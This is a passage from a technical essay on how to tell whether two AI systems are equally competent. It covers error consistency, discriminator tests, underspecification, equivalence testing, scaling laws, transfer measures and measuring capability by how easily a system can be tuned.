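A much stricter rule counts two systems as equal only if they choose each action with the same probability in every situation. Such systems earn the same return under any reward function and any mix of conditions. But the rule counts some equally skilled systems as unequal. If a maze has two exits at the same distance, an agent that always takes the left one and an agent that always takes the right one are equally good at leaving it.

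Partial agreement is still informative. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether two systems fail on the same inputs. Two accurate systems agree on most inputs by chance, so their measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two systems that each pass 70 of 100 tests have c_exp = 0.58, but κ can take very different values:

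| Tests that both systems fail | Same outcome | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 1 |
| 9 | 58% | 0 |
| 0 | 40% | −0.43 |

In the top row, the two systems stay tied however often each of these tests occurs. In the other rows, giving more weight to tests that only one system passes will break the tie.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers. Both were about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, but they did not tend to fail on the same ones. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The errors of CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble primate vision, matched people's no better (0.066) but closely matched those of ResNet-50 (0.711).

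High consistency does not prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that sort any list into the same order by different steps. Simple versions of Quicksort become very slow on some lists, so two programs whose outputs had always matched could perform differently under a time limit.

Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a system gives, so two models that give different wrong answers to every question count as agreeing every time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a version for language models that uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer. It finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

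Other studies also found that language models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had a mean correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Two current language models with equal scores are therefore more likely to stay tied when the mix of questions changes than a model and a person with equal scores.

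Shared errors distort scores when a language model does the grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Such a judge can give equal scores to two systems that are not equally competent.

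### Behaviour that a discriminator cannot tell apart

William_S, replying to Mikulik's note, suggested a discriminator test that counts two systems as equally competent if a trained classifier cannot tell their behaviour apart. The test is attractive because it does not require inferring a reward function.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain what such a classifier compares. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less:

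ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

If a reward R depends only on the situation s and action a, the return of a policy π is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · R(s, a) over all situation-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure ρ therefore earn the same return under every such reward.

Conversely, two policies with equal return under every possible reward must make identical choices, at least in the situations they reach. If a reward is 1 for one action in one situation and 0 otherwise, two policies with equal return under it take that action in that situation equally often. Repeating this for every pair of situation and action shows that the policies' occupancy measures are identical, and Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy.

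Their method trains a copy in a loop:

1. Record the original agent's situations and actions.
2. Let the copy act in the environment and record the same things.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the two sets of records apart.
4. Adjust the copy so that its behaviour looks more like the original's to the discriminator, and return to step 2.

An ideal discriminator can do no better than chance when the two occupancy measures match. Otherwise, its best possible score gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between them.

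Behavioural cloning skips the practice in the environment and fits the copy to recorded pairs of situations and actions, treating each pair separately. A small mistake can then take the copy into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, Ho and Ermon's clones never exceeded 60% of the original's performance, while copies trained with the discriminator matched the original with every amount of recorded data they tried. But cloning needed less data than the discriminator method on Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target.

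A discriminator can fail to distinguish a clone from the original even when the clone fails in use. Suppose that, in situations from the original's recordings, a clone picks the original's action 99% of the time. Given only those situations and the action each agent would take, even a perfect discriminator is right just 50.5% of the time. But over a run of 200 steps, the clone has a 13% chance of never deviating (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If it cannot recover from a deviation, it fails in the other 87% of runs. Ho and Ermon's method avoids this error by recording the copy's own runs. But a discriminator may still score at chance because it is too weak or has too few examples, and runs in one set of mazes do not show how the copy would act in another.

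The opposite error occurs with equally skilled agents. If one agent passes every obstacle on the left and the other mirrors that route on the right, both may reach the exit in the same time, yet a discriminator given their positions will distinguish them almost perfectly. The researcher could give it only outcomes, such as time taken and collisions, but choosing which outcomes count means specifying a goal again.

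Ho and Ermon discuss a related compromise, in which a copy has to do at least as well as the original under every reward in a limited class. They consider it a weakness that such a copy may not behave like the original, but this is an advantage for measuring competence. If the class consisted of rewards for speed and for avoiding collisions, the left-hand and right-hand agents would count as equal, while a fast agent would still be distinguished from a slow one.

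### Ties that hold only in training conditions

Under all of these rules, whether two systems count as equally competent depends on which examples researchers test them on. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On those examples, the copies nearly satisfied both the equal-score rule and the identical-choice rule.

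McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. They differed much less on most other types of sentence, so copies that had tied could be told apart only by a test that separated reliance on shared words from use of grammar.

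Later work found a trace of this difference in the networks' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the copies that handled such sentences relatively well and the copies that relied on shared words occupied separate regions of low training error, so the difference existed before anyone tested them on the new sentences.

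In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The ImageNet scores gave little indication of which networks would do better on the altered images.

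The networks also disagreed more in new conditions. Two of them gave different labels to 24.5% of ImageNet images from a set of 113 categories, but to 50.9% of images from the same categories in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of this increase is expected because accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, and networks that are often wrong have more ways to disagree. But accuracy on ObjectNet also varied more between networks than it would if errors were randomly distributed, which was not the case for accuracy on ImageNet.

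These results are compatible with the trend among image classifiers that underlies effective robustness, because the trend doesn't predict which of two networks at 75.9% will do better. A spread of a few points barely affects the trend, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether two particular systems are equal. BERT's 66-point range was far larger, so a tie in training conditions can provide almost no evidence about how systems compare in some new conditions.

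### Performance and competence

Two systems can also perform differently on a test because it suits one of them better. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between performance, which is what a creature does, and competence, which is the knowledge or capacity behind it. (In machine learning, "competence" often means how well a system achieves a goal in given conditions, which is closer to Firestone's "performance".) Systems with similar competence can therefore perform differently, and when two systems perform similarly, the causes may not be the same.

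Babies stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this when they drop toys. A test that avoids such a physical limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

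Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier may be invisible to people. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them also misled people who saw the images briefly.
- **Give people machine limits.** Some networks label meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or bagels, but they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
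- **Fit the task to each system.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the patches had been selected for people. With patches selected for networks, networks showed the same collapse.

Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine networks performed at or near chance when they had to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, and Firestone found no limitation in the test that would explain the networks' failure. A comparison can also be unfair if it scores machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against.

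Comparing two AI systems requires the same care. An agent that receives a maze as text and one that sees it as an image may need different presentations of the same maze, and a shared time limit may penalise the slower one for its hardware. The test also needs to fit each system's goals. Psychologists studying how animals learn from rewards give rats water and human adults money, because money doesn't motivate rats. Researchers can likewise grade an agent that runs past the coin on how well it runs right. If two agents pursue different goals, however, their returns have no common unit, and researchers need to compare something else, such as how much training it takes to reproduce each agent's performance.

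### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose two systems each pass 70 of 100 independent tests. The observed difference in pass rates is zero, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.065, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with a true difference of 12 percentage points across all possible tests.

A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the systems were equal, so it can't establish that they are. If the true pass rates were 70% and 60%, a comparison with 100 tests each would miss the difference about two times in three. With ten tests each, even 7 passes to 4 would not be significant. So if a researcher trained a new system until the difference was no longer significant, they would tend to stop sooner if they ran fewer tests.

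Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger in either direction. With a margin of 5 points and a 5% risk of error in each direction, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −5 and +5 points. If both systems pass 70% of their tests, this requires

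n ≥ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 455

tests per system, even when the observed difference is exactly zero. Truly equal systems will usually differ a little in any sample. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they are equal, the researcher needs about 1,440 tests per system. Showing equality separately in cluttered and open mazes requires a sample for each.

Giving both systems the same tests can reduce the number needed, because tests that both pass or both fail add no uncertainty about the difference. If two systems have equal pass rates but different outcomes on a share d of the tests, the number of tests needed is roughly n ≥ d × (1.645 / 0.05)². If both pass 70% of the tests and their errors are independent, d is 0.42 and n is still 455. If they differ on only 10% of the tests, about 110 are enough. Systems that fail the same tests are easier to prove equal, and more likely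 to remain equal when the mix of tests changes.

Running more tests cannot correct for having trained each system only once. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The standard deviation of test-set error between runs was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With the variation due to the particular test examples removed, the paper estimated standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points. Most of the variation between runs of the smaller model was therefore noise from the test set, while most of the variation for the larger model was real. Someone comparing two training methods on the larger model, with one run of each, could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

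## Training a fresh system until it matches

Once a researcher has inferred a reward and decided what counts as equal performance, the rest of the procedure that William_S suggested under Mikulik's note is an ordinary training experiment:

1. Choose a learner, meaning a network design, a training algorithm and its settings. Keep it the same for every tested system.
2. Generate many levels in the new conditions and set some aside for testing. Measure the tested system's return on the test levels, under its inferred reward.
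3. Train the learner from scratch on the other levels with the same reward, pausing at regular intervals to run it on the test levels.
4. Record how many steps it had taken when its return reached the tested system's.

The test levels have to be separate from the training levels because a learner that trained on the ten test mazes could memorise the routes and quickly match a system that can solve any maze. William_S proposed treating a higher count as a sign of greater competence.

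### A ranking of three agents

Suppose that a researcher tests three agents in new mazes. Agents A and B both head for a corner, while agent C simply moves right. A fresh learner that trains to reach the corner succeeds in 60% of mazes after 2 million steps and in 90% after 8 million. It masters moving right in half a million. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Agent | Inferred goal | Success | Steps to match |
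|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reach the corner | 90% | 8 million |
| B | Reach the corner | 60% | 2 million |
| C | Move right | 99% | 0.5 million |

A and B share a goal, so the count ranks them in the same order as their success rates. It also indicates how far apart they are, since the learner needed three times as much training for the last 30 points of success as for the first 60. C almost never fails but ranks last because its goal is so easy to learn.

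The count therefore mixes skill with the difficulty of the goal, which is not always a fault. Someone who never loses at noughts and crosses has shown less skill than someone who wins most of their games at a chess club, but a measure that ignored difficulty would rank them the other way round. A measure of how much a system could achieve in pursuit of a wrong goal should take difficulty into account.

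Capability robustness, by contrast, concerns how much of its competence an agent keeps in new conditions. To measure it, the researcher also needs to count the steps a fresh learner takes to match each agent in its training conditions. Suppose that the learner needs 40 million steps to match A there and half a million to match C. A's count is then four fifths lower in the new mazes and C's is the same, so C is the more robust agent although it has shown less skill. This comparison can mislead if the new mazes have fewer obstacles, because A's count will fall even if A has lost no skill. The researcher can check for this by comparing how long the learner takes to reach a fixed success rate, such as 90%, in both sets of mazes.

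C may also have skills that its goal never calls for. An agent that only moves right never shows whether it could find a hidden corner, so a low count is not an upper bound on its abilities.

### Intrinsic performance

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses almost the same measure for a different purpose. It defines a policy's intrinsic performance as the least computation needed to train a model to the same return, averaged over random seeds. The model can be any size within a fixed family of models that share one design and training method.

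They wanted a scale on which progress is smooth, which return often is not. In the video game StarPilot, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, but Hilton and colleagues note that averaging 15 or 20 takes little more. Five extra points can therefore represent a lot of learning or hardly any. Measured in computation, performance followed a regular pattern in all their environments:

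I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters in the model, E is the number of steps it has taken in the environment, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. Performance rises when either term on the right shrinks, but it can keep rising without limit only if both do. If N stays fixed, more steps eventually stop helping, so a small learner levels off however long it trains.

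The definition covers any policy, including one from elsewhere. However, Hilton and colleagues used each environment's own reward in their experiments and did not move agents to new conditions. Their work supports the second half of William_S's proposal, expressing performance as an amount of training, but does not address how to infer a goal.

### How the learner affects the count

A larger network usually needs fewer training steps to reach the same performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed this for language models and found that larger ones also needed less data. Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network trained on StarPilot would match their largest one in about half as many steps.

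The learner's prior knowledge matters far more. Hilton and colleagues estimated that this infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to average about 20 points in StarPilot, which a person can do after a few games. They add that the comparison is unfair, because a network trained from scratch spends much of its training learning to recognise objects on the screen.

For A and B this hardly matters, because any learner that improves steadily at reaching the corner will pass 60% before it passes 90%. The order of A and C is less certain. A learner with a built-in mapping routine might match A in 0.3 million steps but need 0.5 million to match C, which would reverse their ranking. One precaution is to use a fixed set of quite different learners and trust a ranking across goals only if they all agree.

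The ranking of learners can also change during training. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of network on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. The larger network did better than the smaller one with 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations of training, worse with 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again with 10¹⁵. According to the researchers, agents first learn to fight, then largely stop fighting when they learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward. The smaller network could reuse its capacity for the new skill, and it had seen more of the game for the same computation. Which learner needs the least computation to match a tested agent can therefore depend on how good that agent is.

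Counting computation instead of steps removes the advantage that large networks get from taking fewer steps that each require more computation. Hilton and colleagues treat training computation as proportional to N × E, where N is the number of parameters in the network and E is the number of environment steps. If running the environment takes as much computation per step as a network with N_e parameters, the formula becomes (N + N_e) × E. Suppose that a learner with 1 million parameters matches an agent in 12 million steps, and one with 4 million parameters does so in 5 million. By the first formula, the smaller learner uses less computation, at 12 units to 20. But if the environment is a slow simulator that takes as much computation per step as a network with 10 million parameters, the larger learner uses less, at 70 units to 132. Researchers who publish a count should therefore state which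 computation it includes.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

The same goal can also be quick or slow to learn depending on how the researcher writes the reward. A sparse reward gives 1 point for reaching the corner and nothing before then. A shaped reward also rewards getting closer. Potential shaping does this by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ might be minus the distance to the corner. If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, the added terms cancel over the run except for one that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The shaped reward gives the learner feedback at each step. With the sparse reward, the learner may wander for millions of steps before it first finds the corner.

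Inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot distinguish the two versions, so it may return either, and the count will depend on which one it returns. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two rewards that differ only by potential shaping under one discount factor can rank policies very differently under another, even if the two factors are almost equal. The learner should therefore use the same discount factor that the researcher assumed when inferring the reward.

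Hilton and colleagues measured a related effect with a deliberately simple task, labelling handwritten digits for 1 point per correct label. They varied how far back the training algorithm spread the credit for each point, from the latest answer alone to roughly the last 256. Except at the shortest settings, the number of labels a network needed to reach 99% accuracy rose almost linearly with this distance. The digits and the target accuracy stayed the same, so the extra training was needed to work out which answer had earned the point.

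A researcher could try several shaped versions of the reward and report the lowest count. This avoids rating an agent highly just because its reward was hard to learn from, but the result depends on the researcher's skill at shaping rewards.

### Luck and thresholds

Random variation between training runs can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, re-examined a claim that a language model learns faster if it first trains on strings of matching brackets. An earlier study, based on a single run, had reported that this reduced the training text needed to reach the same loss (a measure of prediction error) by 33%. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained their smallest models with three random seeds in each of 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into units for the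 model). In 22 of the 48 combinations, training on brackets first reduced the amount of text needed with some seeds and increased it with others.

Several runs are therefore essential, and the median is a better summary than the mean. If four of five learners match an agent after 6, 7, 8 and 30 million steps, and the fifth has not matched it after 100 million, the median is 8 million but the mean cannot be calculated. Zheng and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

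A learner's measured return is also noisy within a run, so a researcher who stops at the first result above the target will tend to stop too early, especially when tests are frequent and use few levels. Requiring several successive results above the target reduces this bias.

The count is least reliable when the tested agent is nearly perfect. In CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes fell roughly as I^(−0.40) on the game's easy setting and as I^(−0.48) on the hard one. Going from 90% success to 99% divides this ratio by 11. If the trend holds, reaching 99% takes about 400 times as much computation as reaching 90% on the easy setting (11^(1/0.40)) and about 150 times as much on the hard one. Reaching 99% takes four to six times as much as reaching 98%. With 100 test levels, the standard error of a 99% success rate is about one percentage point, so chance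 alone could change the count severalfold. Allowing the learner to stop one point short would have a similar effect.

Zheng and colleagues replaced average return with a score like the Elo ratings of chess players. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 test levels, treated each level as a match won by the agent with the higher return, and calculated ratings from the results. In StarPilot, ten times as much training computation raised an agent's rating by about 241 points, enough to win 80% of matches against the agent with less training. A researcher could add the agent being tested to these matches and use the trend to convert its rating into an amount of training. The conversion would be rough, because the trend did not hold exactly for larger amounts of training. Zheng and colleagues fitted it to agents trained with up to 10¹⁷ operations, then used it to predict the ratings of agents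 trained with 10¹⁹. Those agents scored about 80 points below the prediction, so converting their ratings would give less than half of their actual training.

### Time to threshold and jumpstart

Researchers in transfer learning, the study of how training on one task helps with another, had already compared measures of this sort. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists five, including jumpstart and time to threshold. Jumpstart is how much better a previously trained agent does at the start of a new task than an agent with no earlier training. Time to threshold is how long an agent takes to reach a given level of performance, and transfer has helped if it shortens this time.

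Steps to match is a time-to-threshold measure in which only the fresh system trains and the tested system's performance is the threshold. Taylor and Stone object that thresholds can be arbitrary and that the apparent benefit of transfer depends on which threshold is chosen. William_S's version avoids an arbitrary choice, but each tested system has its own threshold.

Jumpstart would rank the three agents differently. If an untrained agent finds the corner in 5% of mazes and succeeds at moving right in 10%, the jumpstarts are 85 points for A, 55 for B and 89 for C. C moves from last place to first because jumpstart doesn't measure how hard the remaining points are to learn. Taylor and Stone warn that none of their five measures is suitable for comparing results across domains, and C's change in rank is an example of the problem.

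Another of their measures, the transfer ratio, is unsuitable for inferred rewards. It divides the extra reward an agent collects during learning because of transfer by the reward it would have collected without transfer. If an agent collects 1,000 points with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1. If both totals rise by 500 points just for finishing episodes, the ratio drops to 0.5, although the behaviour is unchanged. Such a constant cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. It does not affect steps to match, because it raises the tested system's return and the learner's equally.

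Taylor and Stone also ask whether to include an agent's earlier training in the total or ignore it. The steps-to-match measure ignores it. A system that trained for a billion steps elsewhere may have a count of 8 million, because the fresh learner practises directly in the test conditions.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the idea to language models, with data as the unit. They gave models a long first stage of general training (pre-training) on ordinary English text, then fine-tuned them on Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional Python that a model trained from scratch would need to reach the pre-trained model's loss.

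When Python data was scarce, D_T followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the constants for two kinds of pre-training. The last column applies the formula to a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python.

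| Pre-training data | k | α | β | Effective data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 140 million characters |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 550 million characters |

According to the formula, pre-training on text was equivalent to about 470 times the Python that the model received. The figure from Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves is nearer 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for an individual model. Because α is small, doubling the fine-tuning data increases D_T by only 13%. Making the model ten times as large increases it 2.4-fold.

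Some of the apparent transfer might have come from small amounts of Python in the English text. Before any fine-tuning, the largest models performed as if the text had contained about 0.3% Python, so Hernandez and colleagues deliberately added that much. If the Python already in the text had explained the whole effect, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the effect was transfer from English.

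The formula fails when Python data is plentiful. Small pre-trained models then did worse than models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size can normally use, so their D_T was negative. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pre-training made the weights less able to absorb new information. They tested only one type of network and one target, and left reinforcement learning for later work.

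### When no amount of data is enough

Effective data transferred is finite only if the model trained from scratch eventually catches up. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5, a language model, to forecast series of numbers, starting either from its language-trained weights or from random ones. The models that started from random weights stopped improving while the others kept getting better, and the amount of extra data they would have needed to catch up went to infinity.

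The same experiment shows that jumpstart and later gains can differ. A version of T5 that had also learned to follow instructions did worse than the random start for the first 6 million tokens but ended up well ahead of it. Measuring only the first stage of learning would have made language training look harmful.

The matching amount of data can be hard to estimate, and sometimes it doesn't exist. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, used the same method to value text that a model reads more than once. A token on its second reading was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. But where the learning curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte in the loss shifted the matching amount considerably. Chai and Xiong therefore read their values from measured curves, and these values rose with the amount of training per parameter. Values calculated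 from a fitted formula showed no consistent relation to it. Some runs that repeated a small dataset 16 times had no matching amount, because their loss was worse than after the shortest single pass.

If training ends before the learner matches the tested system, steps to match should be reported as a lower bound, such as "more than 100 million steps". This bound ranks the system above any that the learner did match, but it cannot rank two unmatched systems against each other. It also does not show whether the tested system is exceptionally skilled or the learner is stuck, for instance because it never finds a sparse reward. Trying a larger learner or a shaped reward would help distinguish these explanations.

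### Results with other languages and subjects

de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, pre-trained small models on English, Russian or Chinese and fine-tuned them on other languages, ten in all. They worked in bytes because tokens represent some languages more efficiently than others. Most values of D_T lay between 50 and 100 megabytes, often with little difference between the three starting languages. For Arabic, English was worth 101 megabytes, Russian 99 and Chinese 91. de Souza and colleagues take this as evidence that much of what the models transferred was not specific to any language. They did see larger differences elsewhere: English was worth 121 megabytes for Spanish, and Chinese only 50.

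Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pointed out that the original formula rested on a single pair, English and Python, and did not include the amount of pre-training. He measured loss directly and fitted

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E,

where p is the amount of pre-training, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no training can remove. G, the transfer gap, is the part of the problem that only fine-tuning data can reduce, however long the pre-training. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, G ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopaedia of invented people. For the genome of a house cat it was only 0.55, less than the 1.31 for a statistics textbook, although the model had learned mainly from text. Barnett's explanation is that the genome contains little structure that a model could learn. As with agent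 C, a figure that suggests successful transfer may partly mean that there was not much to learn.

The method has since become a common way to compare training recipes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that the standard recipe would need 2.29 and 5.17 times as much data to match its two improved recipes at 200 million tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports "effective tokens", the amount of unique text that would give the same performance in a single pass. In all this work, both models have the same task, which is known in advance.

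### Whether anyone has run the full procedure

No published experiment appears to combine all three of William_S's steps. The two language-model studies that recovered rewards from tuned models, by Joselowitz and colleagues and by Beigi and colleagues, came close. Both trained new models on the recovered rewards, but under conditions similar to the original tuning. They also compared the new models' behaviour rather than how much training the models needed.

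CoinRun would be a natural place to try this method, because Langosco and colleagues have an agent that runs right instead of fetching the coin, and Hilton and colleagues have trained a family of learners on the game. A first trial could train a learner to move right, save copies after 1, 2 and 4 million steps, and treat each copy as an unknown system. Fresh learners of the same kind should match the copies after about the same numbers of steps. If the counts differed even with the true reward, there would be a problem with the learner or the threshold, but if they differed only with the inferred reward, the problem would be in the inference.

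## Tuning the tested system on the new task

Counting steps to match involves training a new system and leaving the tested one alone. A researcher can instead give the tested system extra training on the intended task in the new conditions and count how much it needs. With this method, a lower count means more competence. For example, if the CoinRun agent learned to fetch the coin after far less tuning than an untrained network needs, it probably had most of the skill already. The researcher chooses the task, so nobody has to infer what the agent was pursuing before.

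### Capability as ease of tuning

Defining capability this way goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which tested whether Codex, OpenAI's programming model, wrote bad code because it couldn't write better code. Each prompt contained three solved problems followed by a new one. Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, inability does not explain the extra bugs.

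Chen and colleagues considered a rival explanation, that the buggy prompts were so far from the training distribution that they impaired the model's ability. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code Codex learned from contains many similar mistakes.

They then listed conditions that are each enough to call a model capable of a task X:

- Someone can get the model to do X by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its pre-training used, by editing its internals, or by some other technique that brings out a latent ability without adding a new one.
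- The model is capable of another task that nobody can do without doing X.

These conditions can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. The first condition is also partly circular, because applying it requires knowing whether a technique brings out an existing ability or adds a new one.

Shah and colleagues define a model as capable of task X in setting Y if people can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, relative to learning X from scratch. Tuning can mean changing the prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They call the definition provisional and hope later work will provide a better one.

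The definition affects which failures count as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues required only that an agent pursue some goal while earning little reward on the intended one. Shah and colleagues also required the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. Tuning Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent without a reliable partner would help show whether it could have found the right order by itself. They relied on less formal evidence for their examples, choosing cases in which the system visibly kept its skills.

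A researcher could turn the definition into a number by dividing the effort the tested system needs to reach a chosen score by the effort an untrained system needs. If the tested system needs 5,000 steps and the untrained system needs 5 million, the ratio is 0.001. The definition does not specify the score, the unit of effort or how small the ratio has to be.

### Hard cases for "quickly" and "from scratch"

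DeepMind trained an agent on a huge variety of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes tuning it on new games for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. The agent earned 39% of a loose upper bound on reward before tuning and 77% after. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps earned about 9%, and on most of the games they earned nothing.

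In one of these games, the agent had to get another player onto a particular floor. The other player was trying to stay near the agent, so the agent only had to lead it there. Before tuning, the agent never succeeded, because it could not see the other player's goal and did not experiment to find out. After tuning, it succeeded consistently. Under the definition, it was capable of playing the game all along, because an agent starting from scratch would probably have learned little in the same time. However, the tuned agent may have learned only that the other player in this game follows it, and not the general skill of finding out what another player wants.

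An agent can also recover so quickly during tuning that the definition overstates its capability. In Shah and colleagues' example of a lost capability, an agent got stuck when they flipped its view. If brief tuning had restored its navigation, because it only needed to relearn which way was up, it would have counted as capable with a flipped view, even though it was helpless there before tuning. Anyone who wants to know how a robot will cope on its first day on an icy floor needs the untuned score as well.

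The opposite problem arises when earlier training interferes with tuning. *Kinetix* (2024) describes a general agent trained for 5 billion steps on random levels of a physics simulation. On new levels, tuning this agent usually worked better than training one from scratch. It could not solve two difficult walking and hopping levels at first, but it completed them competently after tuning, which agents trained from scratch did not do consistently. On a level with large obstacles, however, the tuned agent learned more slowly than an untrained one. Its ratio there would be above 1, so it would not count as having the capability under the definition. But habits from earlier training can slow learning even if the relevant skills are intact, as may have happened with the small language models that pre-training made harder to tune.

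There may also be no natural boundary between quick and slow. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked with copies of language models saved at many points during pre-training. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the early copies scored near chance when they saw only a few examples in the prompt. Scores began to rise once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain threshold. Tuning moved the threshold towards weaker copies, and more tuning data moved it further. The relation was well described by

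E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the amount of tuning data, and k, α and C are fitted constants. The same copy can therefore look incapable after a few hundred examples and capable after several thousand. Reporting the amount of tuning is more informative than a yes or a no.

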